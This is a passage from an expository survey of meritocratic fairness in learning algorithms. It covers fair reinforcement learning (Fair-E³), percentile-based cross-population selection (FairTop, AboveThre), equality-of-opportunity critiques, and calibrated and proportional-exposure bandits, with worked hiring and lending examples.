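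The model is a Markov decision process, the standard one in reinforcement learning. At each step the firm is in one of n states, such as a particular mix of employees and applicants, and picks one of k actions, such as which population to target. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If each step is a year and γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 a year from now and as 0.35 in ten years.

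The long-term value of action a in state s, written Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted total if the firm takes action a now and acts optimally from then on. In the example, recruiting from the broader pool has a value of 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + … = 7.6. Recruiting from the usual pool for one more year and then switching has a value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 7.44.

The rule has the same form as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for any two actions a and a′ available in the current state s,

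if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then the algorithm is at least as likely to choose a as a′.

The firm is therefore allowed to favor the broader pool once it knows the values, but it is never allowed to favor the usual one. As in the original version, it may also choose at random, which makes conditional discrimination possible.

The broader pool is better only if the firm is patient enough that γ is above 0.5. A firm with γ = 0.3 gets 0.74 from the broader pool and 0.86 from the usual one, so applicants from the broader pool are less qualified for that firm.

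### A reward at the end of a line

As in the bandit versions, the rule does not reduce the firm's reward once the firm knows all the values. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) describes the rule's main effect in the bandit setting as more conservative exploration. But when actions change the state, such caution can severely reduce the firm's reward.

Jabbari and colleagues show this with a line of n states. In each state, one action moves the learner a step forward and all the others send it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. The learner can be given all of this information except the size of the last reward.

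If the last reward is 0.5, every action in every state is equally good, and a fair learner must choose at random forever. If the last reward is 1, moving forward is always better. The learner's observations are the same in both cases until it reaches the last state, so it must choose at random until then to be fair in both.

With k = 2 and n = 20, the learner needs 19 forward moves in a row, each with probability one half. On average this takes 2²⁰ − 2 = 1,048,574 steps, or about 2,900 years at one decision a day. A learner without the fairness rule could reach the end in 19 steps, or in at most 209 if it first had to find out which action moves forward in each state. With three actions per state, the fair learner's average rises to about 1.7 billion steps.

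In general, for a fixed discount factor above 1/2, any fair algorithm needs at least about kⁿ steps to come close to the best policy, while ordinary learning algorithms need a number of steps that is only polynomial in n. In a bandit problem, the lottery supplies data about every arm, so it ends after about k³ rounds in the worst case. On the line, however, almost every random sequence of choices leads back to the start before the learner has seen anything new.

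*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026), co-written by one of the rule's inventors, describes the result more broadly, saying that the 2017 paper showed the rule to be incompatible with utility maximization. The two are incompatible for a learner with a realistic amount of time, but not for a decision maker that already knows the values.

### Two ways to relax the rule

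Jabbari and colleagues consider two weaker rules. Under approximate-choice fairness, the probability of choosing an action may exceed that of an equal or better action by at most α. Approximate-action fairness forbids the algorithm from favoring one action over another only if the favored action's long-term value is more than α lower.

The first relaxation barely helps on the line. With two actions and α = 0.1, the learner can move forward with 55 percent probability instead of 50. It then reaches the twentieth state after about 190,000 steps on average, less than a fifth of the time under the exact rule. But the time still grows exponentially with the length of the line. A line of 40 states would take about 30 billion steps, because the learner has to move forward 39 times in a row.

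Approximate-action fairness removes the obstacle. If the last reward is 0.5, moving forward and going back have the same value, and this rule lets the learner favor either. If the last reward is 1, moving forward is better. A learner that knows the map can therefore always move forward without violating the rule.

The relaxed rule gives applicants weaker protection. Two equally good groups may get very different treatment, which approximate-choice fairness would prevent. Small tolerances can also add up. With α = 0.2, the firm in the hiring example may favor its usual pool this year, because the values of 7.44 and 7.6 differ by only 0.16. Next year it faces the same two values and may do so again. If it never switches, it ends up with a total of 6 instead of 7.6 and never hires anyone from the broader pool. No single decision breaks the relaxed rule, so only the firm's interest in its own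 long-term reward gives it a reason to switch.

Jabbari and colleagues defend this version as an improvement on current practice. Companies are often very unsure how well people from underrepresented groups would perform, and a firm following this rule would have to learn about each population with statistical confidence before it could prefer one.

### How Fair-E³ learns

Fair-E³, an algorithm for approximate-action fairness, adapts E³, an earlier method by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Many later methods learn faster than E³, but they tend to treat unfamiliar options as promising until proven otherwise. UCB is unfair because it gives the same bonus for uncertainty.

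Fair-E³ divides the states into known and unknown ones. In an unknown state, it chooses actions at random, which is always fair, for enough steps that any later rewards would hardly count. It uses the resulting trajectories as data. A state becomes known once the algorithm has started enough trajectories there to estimate the rewards, the transition probabilities and the long-term value of every action. The original E³ needs only the rewards and transition probabilities, but a fair algorithm also needs the long-term values because it may not prefer one action to another without knowing roughly what each is worth.

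In a known state, Fair-E³ plans ahead in four steps:

1. It builds a map of the known states and merges all the unknown ones into a single exit.
2. It removes every action whose estimated long-term value is too far below the best one in that state. With α = 0.2, the hiring firm would keep both pools but drop the option of hiring nobody this year, which has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 6.84.
3. From the remaining actions, it computes one plan that earns as much as possible within the known states and another that reaches the exit as quickly as possible.
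4. If the second plan is likely enough to reach the exit within a set time, the algorithm follows it and explores. Otherwise it follows the first plan and exploits what it knows.

Removing actions in step 2 makes both plans fair, because any choice among the remaining actions stays within the tolerance. Without this step, the quickest way to reach an unknown state might involve actions that are much worse than the alternatives. The best overall policy remains available after the removal, since it uses only the best actions.

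At least one of the two plans is always useful. If the best policy earns clearly more than any plan that stays within the known states, the extra reward must come from unknown states. The best policy must then reach those states fairly often, so a plan for reaching them exists. Each exploration adds data about unknown states, and there are only n states to learn.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, Jabbari and colleagues bound the number of steps until the algorithm performs nearly optimally by

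n⁵ × T* × k^(1/(1−γ) + 5) / ( min(α⁴, ε⁴) × ε² × (1−γ)¹² ).

Here ε measures how close to optimal the performance must be, and T* is roughly the time the best policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern. The number of states now appears only as a fifth power. The number of actions, k, has an exponent that depends on 1/(1−γ), which measures how far ahead the firm looks. With two actions, the factor k^(1/(1−γ)) is 1,024 for γ = 0.9, about a million for γ = 0.95 and about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. The factor grows this quickly because random choices follow any particular plan for m steps with probability only 1/kᵐ, so a learner that must look further ahead needs exponentially more trajectories.

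Frequent decisions make this worse. If a firm discounts by 10 percent a year but decides once a week, its discount factor per decision is about 0.998, and the exponential factor is 2⁴⁹⁴.

Even in a mild case, with 20 states, two actions, γ = 0.9, T* = 20 and both tolerances at 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10³⁰ steps. The exact rule's kⁿ exceeds the bound only with more than about 110 states. Jabbari and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the bound. Fair-E³ therefore shows that the relaxed rule changes how the number of steps grows, but it doesn't give a firm a usable method.

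They also present a proof that no approximate-action fair algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on 1/(1−γ), using a shorter version of the same line. In the proof, the learner chooses at random between going forward and back until it sees the last reward. But going forward is never worse in either version of the line they compare, so the relaxed rule doesn't force a learner that knows this to choose at random. The argument seems to need another possible case in which going back is better, which the proof doesn't include. This makes the second lower bound less secure than the one for the exact rule.

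Random data can also mislead a firm that evaluates long-term plans from old records. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, applies the rule to this setting by requiring a method to be at least as likely to pick the best policy as any worse one. The paper tests importance sampling, which gives more weight to past records that the policy under evaluation would have been likely to produce. On a line of ten states, going back yields a reward of 1, and going forward yields nothing until the end, where it yields 10 every time. The records come from 1,000 runs of 200 random choices each. A policy that nearly always goes forward would collect about 1,700 per run, compared with about 200 for one that nearly always goes back. Importance sampling still picked the short-sighted policy about 60 percent of the time, and a common variant did so about 95 percent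 of the time, because the random runs seldom reached the large rewards.

### Value to the firm and merit in the person

Under the original rule, quality was already the lender's expected reward. But the chance of repayment is also a fact about the borrower, and people commonly see it as a reason to grant or refuse a loan. Long-term value is less closely tied to the applicant. Suppose one applicant would do better work than another, but hiring the other would attract more good applicants in later years. If those future applicants add enough value, the rule allows the firm to choose the weaker worker every time and forbids it to favor the stronger one.

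The same reasoning can work against a disadvantaged group. If clients would leave a firm that hired people from a certain minority, hiring them would have low long-term value for the firm, however good their work. The rule would then let the firm reject all of them, treating the clients' prejudice as the applicants' lack of qualification.

A defender could reply that a rule based on immediate reward is no better, since it would stop a firm from investing in the broader pool, and clients can leave within the first year too. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers the older definition, but it doesn't make long-term value a measure of merit. The model also doesn't require the actions to be people. In the hiring example they are recruitment strategies, and treating two strategies equally doesn't guarantee equal treatment of the applicants they reach. Like the original, the rule compares only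 the options available at one moment, and Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether one could extend it across time without a large loss of performance.

Much depends on what the reward measures. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) applies the rule to health workers who can contact only a few patients at a time. The reward is the number of patients who keep to their treatment, so a patient's claim to a visit is based on how much the visit would help that patient over time. This is much closer to a reason the patient could accept, although it favors patients who respond well over those who are worst off.

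Li and Varakantham's algorithm, SoftFair, gives each patient a chance of selection that rises exponentially with this benefit. When there is one visit to allocate and the algorithm's sharpness setting is 2, a patient who would gain 1.0 is about 2.7 times as likely to get it as one who would gain 0.5. Their formal condition is stricter than the original because a strictly better action must have a strictly higher probability. A lottery that gives all patients equal chances therefore violates this condition. Always visiting the ten of 100 patients who would benefit most also violates it, because the other 90 would all have zero chance despite their different needs. In one simulation with 100 patients and ten visits in each of 100 rounds, a standard method that selects the patients who would benefit most never reached almost half of them.

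In another test, on a model of sleep apnea patients who need to use a breathing device consistently, SoftFair achieved 93 percent of the benefit of a planner without the fairness rule, compared with 79 percent for random selection. SoftFair knows in advance how patients respond to visits, so these results leave out the losses from having to learn this, which are large under the fairness rule.

More recent work departs from the rule. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) returns to selection by current qualifications and argues that chance and network effects can produce unfairness in the long run even if every decision is meritocratic. Jabbari and Wang replace the comparison of actions with a limit on the difference between two groups' average scores.

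Their model also keeps the lender's profit separate from the borrower's gain, whereas a single long-term value combines the two or ignores one. Suppose a lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 from a default, while the borrower's credit score rises by 50 points or falls by 100. A borrower with a 60 percent chance of repaying brings the lender an average profit of 0.2 but loses 10 points on average. Jabbari and Wang call such people "extractive candidates" and assume for most of their analysis that there are none. Under the 2017 rule with profit as the reward, this borrower could count as better qualified than someone who would benefit from a loan but earn the lender less.

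## Qualification as rank within one's own group

A lender can compare any two applicants by their chances of repaying, but some selectors have no such common scale. *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* (Kearns, Roth and Wu, 2017) gives the example of a university department that can hire three people from any subfields. The department can compare two cryptographers by their publications, citations and letters of recommendation, but it can't compare a cryptographer with a roboticist this way because subfields differ in how much people publish, how often they cite each other and how they write letters.

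Kearns and colleagues therefore define quality as a person's true percentile, the share of that person's own population who score lower. A cryptographer who is better than 95 percent of cryptographers is then as qualified as a roboticist who is better than 95 percent of roboticists. The population is everyone who might apply in a typical year, and the department sees only a small sample of it. If ten cryptographers apply, there is a 35 percent chance that none belongs to the top tenth of the subfield, but one will still rank first among the applicants. A professor who writes that a candidate is among the five best students of the last 16 years is trying to tell the department where the candidate ranks in the wider population.

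Treating subfields unequally can also mean treating men and women unequally. Kearns and colleagues cite figures for computing conferences between 1998 and 2008, where the share of female authors ranged from 10 to 44 percent.

In the model, n candidates from several populations compete for k places, and m is the smallest number of candidates from any one population. Each candidate has one numerical score. The selector's loss is the average distance of the selected people from the top of their populations, where someone at the 95th percentile is at a distance of 0.05. A selector who took the top k/n of every population would have a loss of k/(2n), and regret is the loss beyond this benchmark. With 15 places for 150 candidates, the benchmark is 0.05, or an average percentile of 95.

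### Before, during and after the selection

Kearns and colleagues distinguish three versions of the rule, which differ in how much a candidate may know and still have no complaint. Suppose ten cryptographers and ten roboticists apply for one post. Ana is a cryptographer at the 95th percentile, and Ben is a roboticist at the 90th. The department tosses a coin to choose between the top-ranked cryptographer and the top-ranked roboticist.

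Ex-ante fairness applies before candidates know who else will apply. It requires that a better candidate have at least as good a chance of selection as a worse one, averaged over all possible applicant pools. Ana ranks first in her subfield if the nine other cryptographers are all weaker, which has a probability of 0.95⁹, or 63 percent. For Ben the probability is 0.90⁹, or 39 percent. Ana's chance of getting the post is therefore about 32 percent and Ben's about 19 percent, so the selection is ex-ante fair to Ana.

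Ex-interim fairness is for candidates who know the pool but not the result of the coin toss. Suppose a cryptographer at the 97th percentile has also applied, while Ben is the best of the roboticists. Ana now has no chance and Ben has an even one, although her true percentile is higher. Ex-interim fairness forbids this by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the possible pools, one candidate has a better chance than another only if that candidate's true percentile is higher. This is the 2016 rule with a new definition of quality. The department could comply by drawing lots among all twenty applicants.

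If Ben wins that lottery, Ana can still object that someone less qualified got the post. Ex-post fairness rules out even this complaint, because the department may select a person only if it also selects everyone more qualified.

Ex-ante fairness is easy to achieve when all pools have the same size. The department can take the k candidates who rank highest in their own pools and break ties by lot, and its regret is at most 1/m. This method fails when the pools are unequal. If twenty cryptographers and ten roboticists apply for one post, the best cryptographer is in the top 5 percent of her pool, but the best roboticist is only in the top 10 percent of his. The post therefore always goes to a cryptographer, even if a roboticist at the 99th percentile applies.

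Ex-post fairness is impossible, since the department would have to identify the k best people from a sample without error. Most of the paper is about ex-interim fairness, which is possible but lowers the quality of the people selected.

### Why the exact rule leads to a lottery

The proof uses two populations whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The selector knows the shape and spread of the curves but not their centers. With 100 candidates from each population, it can estimate each center to within about 0.1.

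Suppose a cryptographer scores 1.0 above the estimated center for her subfield, and a roboticist scores 1.1 above the estimated center for his. The roboticist looks slightly better, but both centers are uncertain. There is about a 24 percent chance that the cryptographer has the higher true percentile, so a fair algorithm must not favor either of them. For the same reason, it must not favor either the roboticist or a second cryptographer who scores 1.2 above her subfield's center. The two cryptographers must then have equal chances, even though the department knows for certain that the second is better.

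The chain continues in both directions, alternating between the subfields, and breaks only far out in the tails, where candidates are so few that the gaps between them exceed the uncertainty. Nearly everyone else must have the same chance of selection, so the average selected candidate is mediocre. Kearns and colleagues prove that if δ is below 0.0002 and the number of places grows somewhat faster than √m, the regret of any fair algorithm stays above a fixed constant on some pair of populations. The number of places must grow this fast because a selector with very few places could fill them with the outliers beyond the end of the chain.

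More applicants don't help. With 10,000 candidates from each subfield, the uncertainty about the centers falls to 0.01, but 100 times as many people fill the gaps. FairBandits could eventually break up its chains because the number of groups stayed fixed while the data grew, whereas here every new data point is also a new candidate whom the algorithm must treat fairly.

### How FairTop works

Kearns and colleagues therefore relax the rule. A worse candidate's chance may exceed a better one's, but by no more than a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1 the worse candidate may be 11 percent more likely to get a place, with ε = 1 about 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 10 about 22,000 times. The condition resembles differential privacy, a standard for data protection that limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any published result. The algorithm, FairTop, borrows its methods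 from that field and has four steps:

1. Divide each candidate's rank by the number of candidates in the same pool. The best of 50 gets p̂ = 1/50 = 0.02, and lower is better.
2. Divide p̂ by a measure of its uncertainty, c(p̂) = 9 ln(2n/δ) √(p̂/m). The result is the candidate's normalized score.
3. Add random noise to each score, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero, and its density falls off exponentially on both sides.
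4. Select the k candidates with the lowest noisy scores.

Rank estimates are more accurate at the extremes of a pool than in the middle, and the second step accounts for this. Among 100 candidates, the estimate for the best one is usually within one or two percentile points of the true position, while the estimate for the median candidate is typically off by about five. The normalized score is √(m p̂) divided by the constant 9 ln(2n/δ). If the smallest pool has 50 candidates, its first, fourth and 25th have scores of 1, 2 and 5 before the division. The eighth candidate in a pool of 100 gets the same score as the fourth in that pool of 50.

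If all the percentile estimates are within their error margins, a more qualified candidate's normalized score can be worse than a less qualified candidate's by at most 1. Adding Laplace noise to the scores limits the effect of this difference. Shifting a Laplace distribution with scale b by 1 changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Comparing two candidates involves two such factors, so the less qualified candidate's chance of selection is at most e^(2/b) times the more qualified candidate's, which is e^ε times when b = 2/ε.

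FairTop uses only ranks and ignores the raw scores, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the score distributions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

(1/ε) × √( (k/n + 1/m) / m ) + 1/(mε²).

If ε is fixed and the pools grow in a fixed ratio, this becomes √k/m. For 15 places and pools of 100 and 50, it is about 0.077. It falls to 0.024 with ten times as many candidates and places, and to 0.008 if only the number of candidates increases tenfold. The exact rule allows no such improvement. But strict fairness still requires large pools. With ε = 0.1, the last term alone is 100/m, so the bound guarantees nothing until the smallest pool has well over 100 candidates.

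### One noisy threshold per subfield

FairTop can pick the third-ranked cryptographer and reject the first, a mistake that anyone with the list of scores can see. The mistake is avoidable because the department knows the exact order of candidates within each subfield. A variant called AboveThre adds noise to the threshold instead of to the candidates' scores. It starts from k/n, the normalized score of someone exactly at the cutoff, and adds one draw of Laplace noise for each population. Each candidate whose score is better than their population's noisy threshold gets a place.

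Within each subfield, AboveThre always selects from the top of the ranking without skipping anyone, so it is ex-post fair. Between subfields, it satisfies the same approximate ex-interim rule as FairTop, and its regret is of a similar size. However, the selector can no longer control exactly how many candidates are selected. When the pools are of similar size, the number selected differs from k by roughly √k, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A university that admits 2,500 students might tolerate a deviation of about 50, but the department with three posts could not use the method.

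Kearns and colleagues also consider selection in repeated rounds, where a department can compare this year's candidates with those of earlier years, who no longer compete for places. After T rounds, the average regret of a version of FairTop falls roughly as 1/(ε√(mT)), so even a small subfield can accumulate enough records for accurate percentiles. This assumes the subfield's standards stay the same over the years.

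### The simulation

Kearns and colleagues tested FairTop with pools of 100 and 50 candidates, 15 places to fill and ε = 10. Scores in each pool followed a bell curve with a randomly chosen center. They redrew the noise 100,000 times and counted how often each candidate got a place. In the worst case, a less qualified candidate was selected 1.56 times as often as a more qualified one, far below the factor of 22,000 that the theorem allows.

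The regret was about 0.20, so the selected candidates were at about the 75th percentile on average, compared with about the 95th for the best possible choice and the 50th for a plain lottery. With δ = 0.05, the formula as printed would give an average percentile of only about 53, because its large constant compresses all the normalized scores into a range of less than 0.1, while the noise has a scale of 0.2. The simulation must have used smaller constants, so its results show how well the method can perform after tuning.

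Two simpler methods had lower regret but no fairness guarantee. The first picked the 15 candidates with the highest ranks relative to pool size, and it failed to select exactly the right people in about 87 percent of trials. The second estimated the center of each bell curve and calculated percentiles from it, and it failed in about 53 percent. Both rates approach 100 percent as the pools grow. Neither method randomizes, so after any mistake, the person wrongly rejected had zero chance of being selected and the person wrongly accepted was certain to be, which makes the unfairness ratio infinite.

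This measure treats hiring someone at the 94.1st percentile over someone at the 94.2nd the same as a gross error. The low regret of the simple methods suggests that most of their errors were small. FairTop avoids infinite ratios by giving everyone some chance, but this lowers the average quality of the people selected by about 20 percentile points, so a department might reasonably prefer the small errors.

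The stronger argument for FairTop is that wrong assumptions about how scores are distributed do not affect it. When scores in the second pool are spread evenly over a wide range but the estimating method still assumes a bell curve, that method almost always selects only people from the second pool, because their best scores look extremely rare under the assumed curve. FairTop behaves exactly as before because it uses only ranks.

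### Do equal percentiles mean equal merit?

These guarantees all concern percentiles, so whether they protect merit depends on the assumption that two people at the same percentile of different populations are equally good. Kearns and colleagues mention soccer players, mathematicians and singers as populations with incomparable skills. If a school gives scholarships to all three, there may be no fact beyond their percentiles about who is better, and the assumption is then a decision about how to share the scholarships. When candidates from different groups compete to do the same job, there is a fact about who would do it better, and the assumption can be false.

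Rank within one's own group is a valid measure of qualification if the groups have the same distribution of real ability and the scores preserve the order within each group. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2020) analyzes a case in which ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in two groups, but biased evaluators multiply one group's scores by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.8, a person in that group with an ability of 0.9 scores 0.72 and ranks below someone from the other group with 0.75. Comparing their percentiles within their own groups, 90 and 75, restores the right order. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) links methods that judge scores relative to the group with the "we're all equal" (WAE) worldview.

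Researchers who compare academic fields rely on the same premise. *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems* (2013) states that differences in citation rates between fields do not reflect differences in the quality of papers, and *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity* (2026) uses percentiles to compare journals across disciplines. The premise is plausible for citations, since papers in a field with long reference lists receive more of them whatever their quality. But it doesn't follow that the people in every field are equally able. Percentiles are also less exact here than in the model, where no two scores are equal. Many papers have the same number of citations, and *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (2018) notes that the distortion from these ties varies by field, so the fields never become fully comparable.

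If one subfield attracts stronger people, the rule penalizes its members. Suppose cryptographers are on average half a standard deviation more able than roboticists, on a scale nobody can observe. A cryptographer at the 85th percentile is then more able than a roboticist at the 90th, but counts as less qualified. An algorithm that satisfied the definition could reject the cryptographer every time.

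Ranks within groups can also mislead when one group is evaluated less accurately than another. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) suggests that interviewers may judge candidates from familiar groups more accurately. Suppose ability follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1, but evaluation errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1.5 in the other. A candidate who scores at the 95th percentile of their group has an expected ability at the 93rd percentile in the first group but only the 82nd in the second, where luck contributes more to high scores. Ranking within groups may still be better than applying one cutoff to all raw scores, which would favor the group with larger errors. In the model of *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), guaranteeing each group a minimum selection rate raises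 the quality of those selected compared with a single cutoff.

Another argument for comparing people by percentile is moral, and it doesn't assume that they are equally able. In *Equality of opportunity*, the economist John Roemer (2002) divides a population into types, or groups of people with similar circumstances. He argues that the distribution of effort within a type is a fact about the type, for which no individual in it is responsible. If effort runs from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one, a person with an effort of 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type but at the 25th percentile of the advantaged one. Roemer concludes that the person in the disadvantaged type tried very hard and the person in the advantaged type did not.

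Hild and Voorhoeve (2004), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Dominance*, object that Roemer's method works only if what it is meant to measure has the same distribution in every type. In their example, a misleading advertising campaign has persuaded some people that smoking is less dangerous than it is. These people all care about their health and smoke 5 to 15 cigarettes a day. Among the people the campaign didn't reach, half care about their health and smoke at most 5, and half care little and smoke 10 to 20. Roemer's method treats the heaviest smokers of the two types as having tried equally hard to stay healthy, though the misled one cares about health and the other cares little. Since the misled one smokes 15 cigarettes a day and the other smokes 20, the method even implies that being misled was an advantage.

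Effort is also different from what an employer usually needs. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, point out that employers want people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. They add that ranking people within types doesn't determine how to choose between the best of one type and the best of another. Kearns and colleagues make that choice by treating equal percentiles as equal quality, but Roemer's argument about effort doesn't justify this for every job. In a later paper, *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2024), Roemer holds that surgeons' final examinations should depend on merit alone, because patients bear the consequences.

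A selector can avoid the premise by openly stating its beliefs about the groups. *Fairness and Bias in Online Selection* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2021) also studies candidates who can't be compared across groups, but it gives each group a probability that its best member is the best overall. If the probability is 60 percent for women and 40 percent for men, a selector who sees everyone before choosing does best by always taking the top woman. When candidates arrive one at a time and the selector must decide on each immediately, the best algorithm is much more balanced, and the two groups' chances differ by less than 33 percentage points. This approach still requires someone to supply the probabilities. *Addressing Bias in Online Selection with Limited Budget of Comparisons* (Benomar, Chzhen and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the employer pay for a limited number of assessments that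 directly compare candidates from different universities. Where such a test exists, this is the better remedy because it replaces an assumption with evidence.

### Who decides the populations

A percentile depends on the comparison group. If the strongest theorists choose cryptography, a cryptographer at the 80th percentile of her subfield may be at the 95th percentile of theoretical computer science as a whole. Citation researchers face the same problem, and *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports questions about how sensitive field-adjusted measures are to the choice of field classification. Kearns and colleagues take the populations as given, so whoever defines them can change who counts as qualified without breaking the rule.

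Roemer leaves the choice of circumstances to society's own view of responsibility, but he requires a causal theory of how those circumstances affect the outcome. That would rule out arbitrary divisions. Test scores show why the details matter. Kearns and colleagues mention the argument that scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, aren't comparable between groups because only advantaged groups can pay for preparation courses and repeated attempts. Percentiles within broad groups correct for the average difference, but a poor student in the richer group still has to compete with classmates who had expensive coaching. (Where the populations are ethnic groups, ranking within them is a disputed policy, which *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) considers probably illegal in American hiring today.)

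Smaller, more uniform populations would make the premise more plausible, but they also make percentiles harder to estimate. Roemer's example divides about a million people into 128 types of roughly 8,000 each. An employer with 150 applicants has far fewer people to divide. If it splits them into fifteen populations of ten instead of three of 50, the first term of FairTop's regret bound nearly triples and the second becomes five times as large.

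## Merit as a share: proportional, probabilistic and collective versions

Under the 2016 rule, a tiny advantage in quality can decide who gets a loan every time. Suppose Eva, Finn and Gus apply for one loan, and the lender knows that people like them repay 51, 50 and 20 percent of the time. The rule allows the lender to always choose applicants like Eva and never choose those like Finn.

This matters most when people's income depends on being chosen. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a website that promotes new music albums on its front page. A standard bandit algorithm soon finds the album with the highest click rate and shows only that one, which may drive artists who are almost as good out of business.

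The 2016 rule allows both a winner-take-all choice and an equal lottery, while later proposals exclude at least one of them. The table shows how these proposals would divide the loan among Eva, Finn and Gus. The last row applies if Gus ranks highest within his group.

| Policy | Eva (0.51) | Finn (0.50) | Gus (0.20) | Repayments per 100 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best applicant | 100% | 0% | 0% | 51.0 |
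| Equal lottery | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.3 |
| As often as each would turn out best | 41.4% | 40.5% | 18.1% | 45.0 |
| In proportion to quality | 42.1% | 41.3% | 16.5% | 45.5 |
| In proportion to e^(10 × quality) | 51.3% | 46.4% | 2.3% | 49.8 |
| By the probability of being the best, given 100 past loans to each type of applicant | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 50.6 |
| Highest percentile in own group | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.0 |

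### As often as each person would turn out best

*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, by Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, requires the lender to choose each applicant as often as that applicant would turn out best if everyone got a loan. Applicants who tie for best split the credit equally. If the three repay independently, only Eva would repay on 20.4 percent of days (0.51 × 0.50 × 0.80), and she gets full credit for those days. On another 20.4 percent, Eva and Finn would both repay and Gus would not, so Eva gets half the credit. On the 19.6 percent of days when all three would default, she gets a third of the credit. Her credit across all combinations adds up to 41.4 percent, so the lender must choose her that often.

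Liu and colleagues combine this with a smoothness condition, under which people with similar outcomes must have similar chances. In their main result, two applicants' chances may differ by at most twice the difference in their repayment rates, plus a small tolerance. Eva's chance may then exceed Finn's by little more than two percentage points, so the lender can't always choose her. Smoothness alone would let the lender slightly favor Finn, so Liu and colleagues also require calibration.

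When the outcome is either repayment or default, exact calibration always gives a better applicant a higher chance of selection, so it satisfies the 2016 rule. With other rewards, calibration can violate the rule. For example, one salesperson might always earn the firm 1.0, while another earns it 1.1 with 60 percent probability and otherwise nothing. The second averages only 0.66 but earns more than the other 60 percent of the time, so calibration favors the worse candidate.

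The calibrated chances also depend on how much the selector knows. If the selector could tell from the applications exactly who would repay, calibration would always pick someone who would, as long as there was such an applicant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in that case their complaint about tiny advantages no longer applies to the 2016 rule.

No algorithm can be exactly calibrated while it is still learning the repayment rates, so Liu and colleagues allow deviations and count them as fairness regret. This adds up, over all rounds, how far each person's chance of being picked falls below the calibrated chance. An equal lottery among Eva, Finn and Gus adds about 0.15 per round. Smoothness, by contrast, must hold in every round with high probability. Their algorithm starts with lotteries. After that, in each round it draws repayment rates that are plausible given its data, simulates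 an outcome for each applicant and picks the applicant with the best one. Its fairness regret is at most of order (kT)^(2/3) for k groups and T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### A share in proportion to merit

Wang and colleagues instead give each option a share of the exposure in proportion to its merit. The designer chooses a merit function f, which turns quality q into a positive number, and the chance of option i must be

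f(qᵢ) / (f(q₁) + … + f(q_k)).

The merit function determines how much a small advantage counts. If f(q) = q, Eva and Finn have almost equal chances, and Gus's chance is about two-fifths of Eva's. With e^(10q), Gus has almost no chance, and with e^(500q), Eva would get more than 99 percent of the loans. The designer has to judge which function is fair, because the data can't determine that.

Wang and colleagues describe calibrated fairness as a special case of their rule, but the table shows slightly different chances for the two. No merit function can reproduce calibration exactly for all repayment rates, because a person's chance depends on the others' rates differently under calibration than under the rule.

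As long as f increases with quality, the target satisfies the 2016 rule, since better people get better chances and equally good people get equal chances. It is also much stricter, because it excludes both the equal lottery and always choosing the best. A lender under the 2016 rule loses money only while it learns. But even after it has finished learning, a lender that shares loans in proportion to quality gets about 550 fewer repayments per 10,000 loans than one that always picks Eva. Wang and colleagues measure reward regret against the fair policy, so their measure doesn't count this loss, and a lender that always picked Eva would have a regret of about −550 over those 10,000 loans.

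During learning, they count unfairness instead of forbidding it. Their fairness regret adds up the absolute differences between actual and fair chances. An algorithm that overestimates Finn may therefore favor him over Eva for a while, which the 2016 rule forbids. One of their algorithms, FairX-UCB, considers all the qualities that fit its confidence intervals. It picks those under which proportional sharing would earn the most, and shares out the chances as if they were true. Its fairness regret is at most of order

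L√(kT)/γ,

where L is the steepest slope of the merit function and γ is the lowest merit anyone can have.

If merits can be close to zero (small γ) or the merit function is very steep (large L), tiny errors about quality change the shares a lot. Wang and colleagues prove that for some such functions, every algorithm has a fairness regret of at least 0.015T in the worst case, so the average unfairness per round never disappears. The bound can be useless even for functions that meet its conditions. With the merit function e^(10q) and qualities anywhere between 0 and 1, L/γ is about 220,000. For three applicants, the bound then guarantees nothing until about 36 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

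The algorithms learned much faster in experiments. In one, Wang and colleagues turned a biological dataset with 14 classes into a bandit problem. After two million rounds, standard algorithms gave almost all exposure to one arm, although another had only slightly lower merit. The fair algorithms gave each arm close to its proportional share of exposure.

Proportional sharing can be impossible when there is more than one place to allocate. If a lender has two loans for three applicants with merits of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the strongest applicant's proportional share would be a 164 percent chance of a loan. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) extends the approach to problems where each arm's condition changes over time, but notes that it can't guarantee proportionality for more than one choice per round.

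### Chances that follow the evidence

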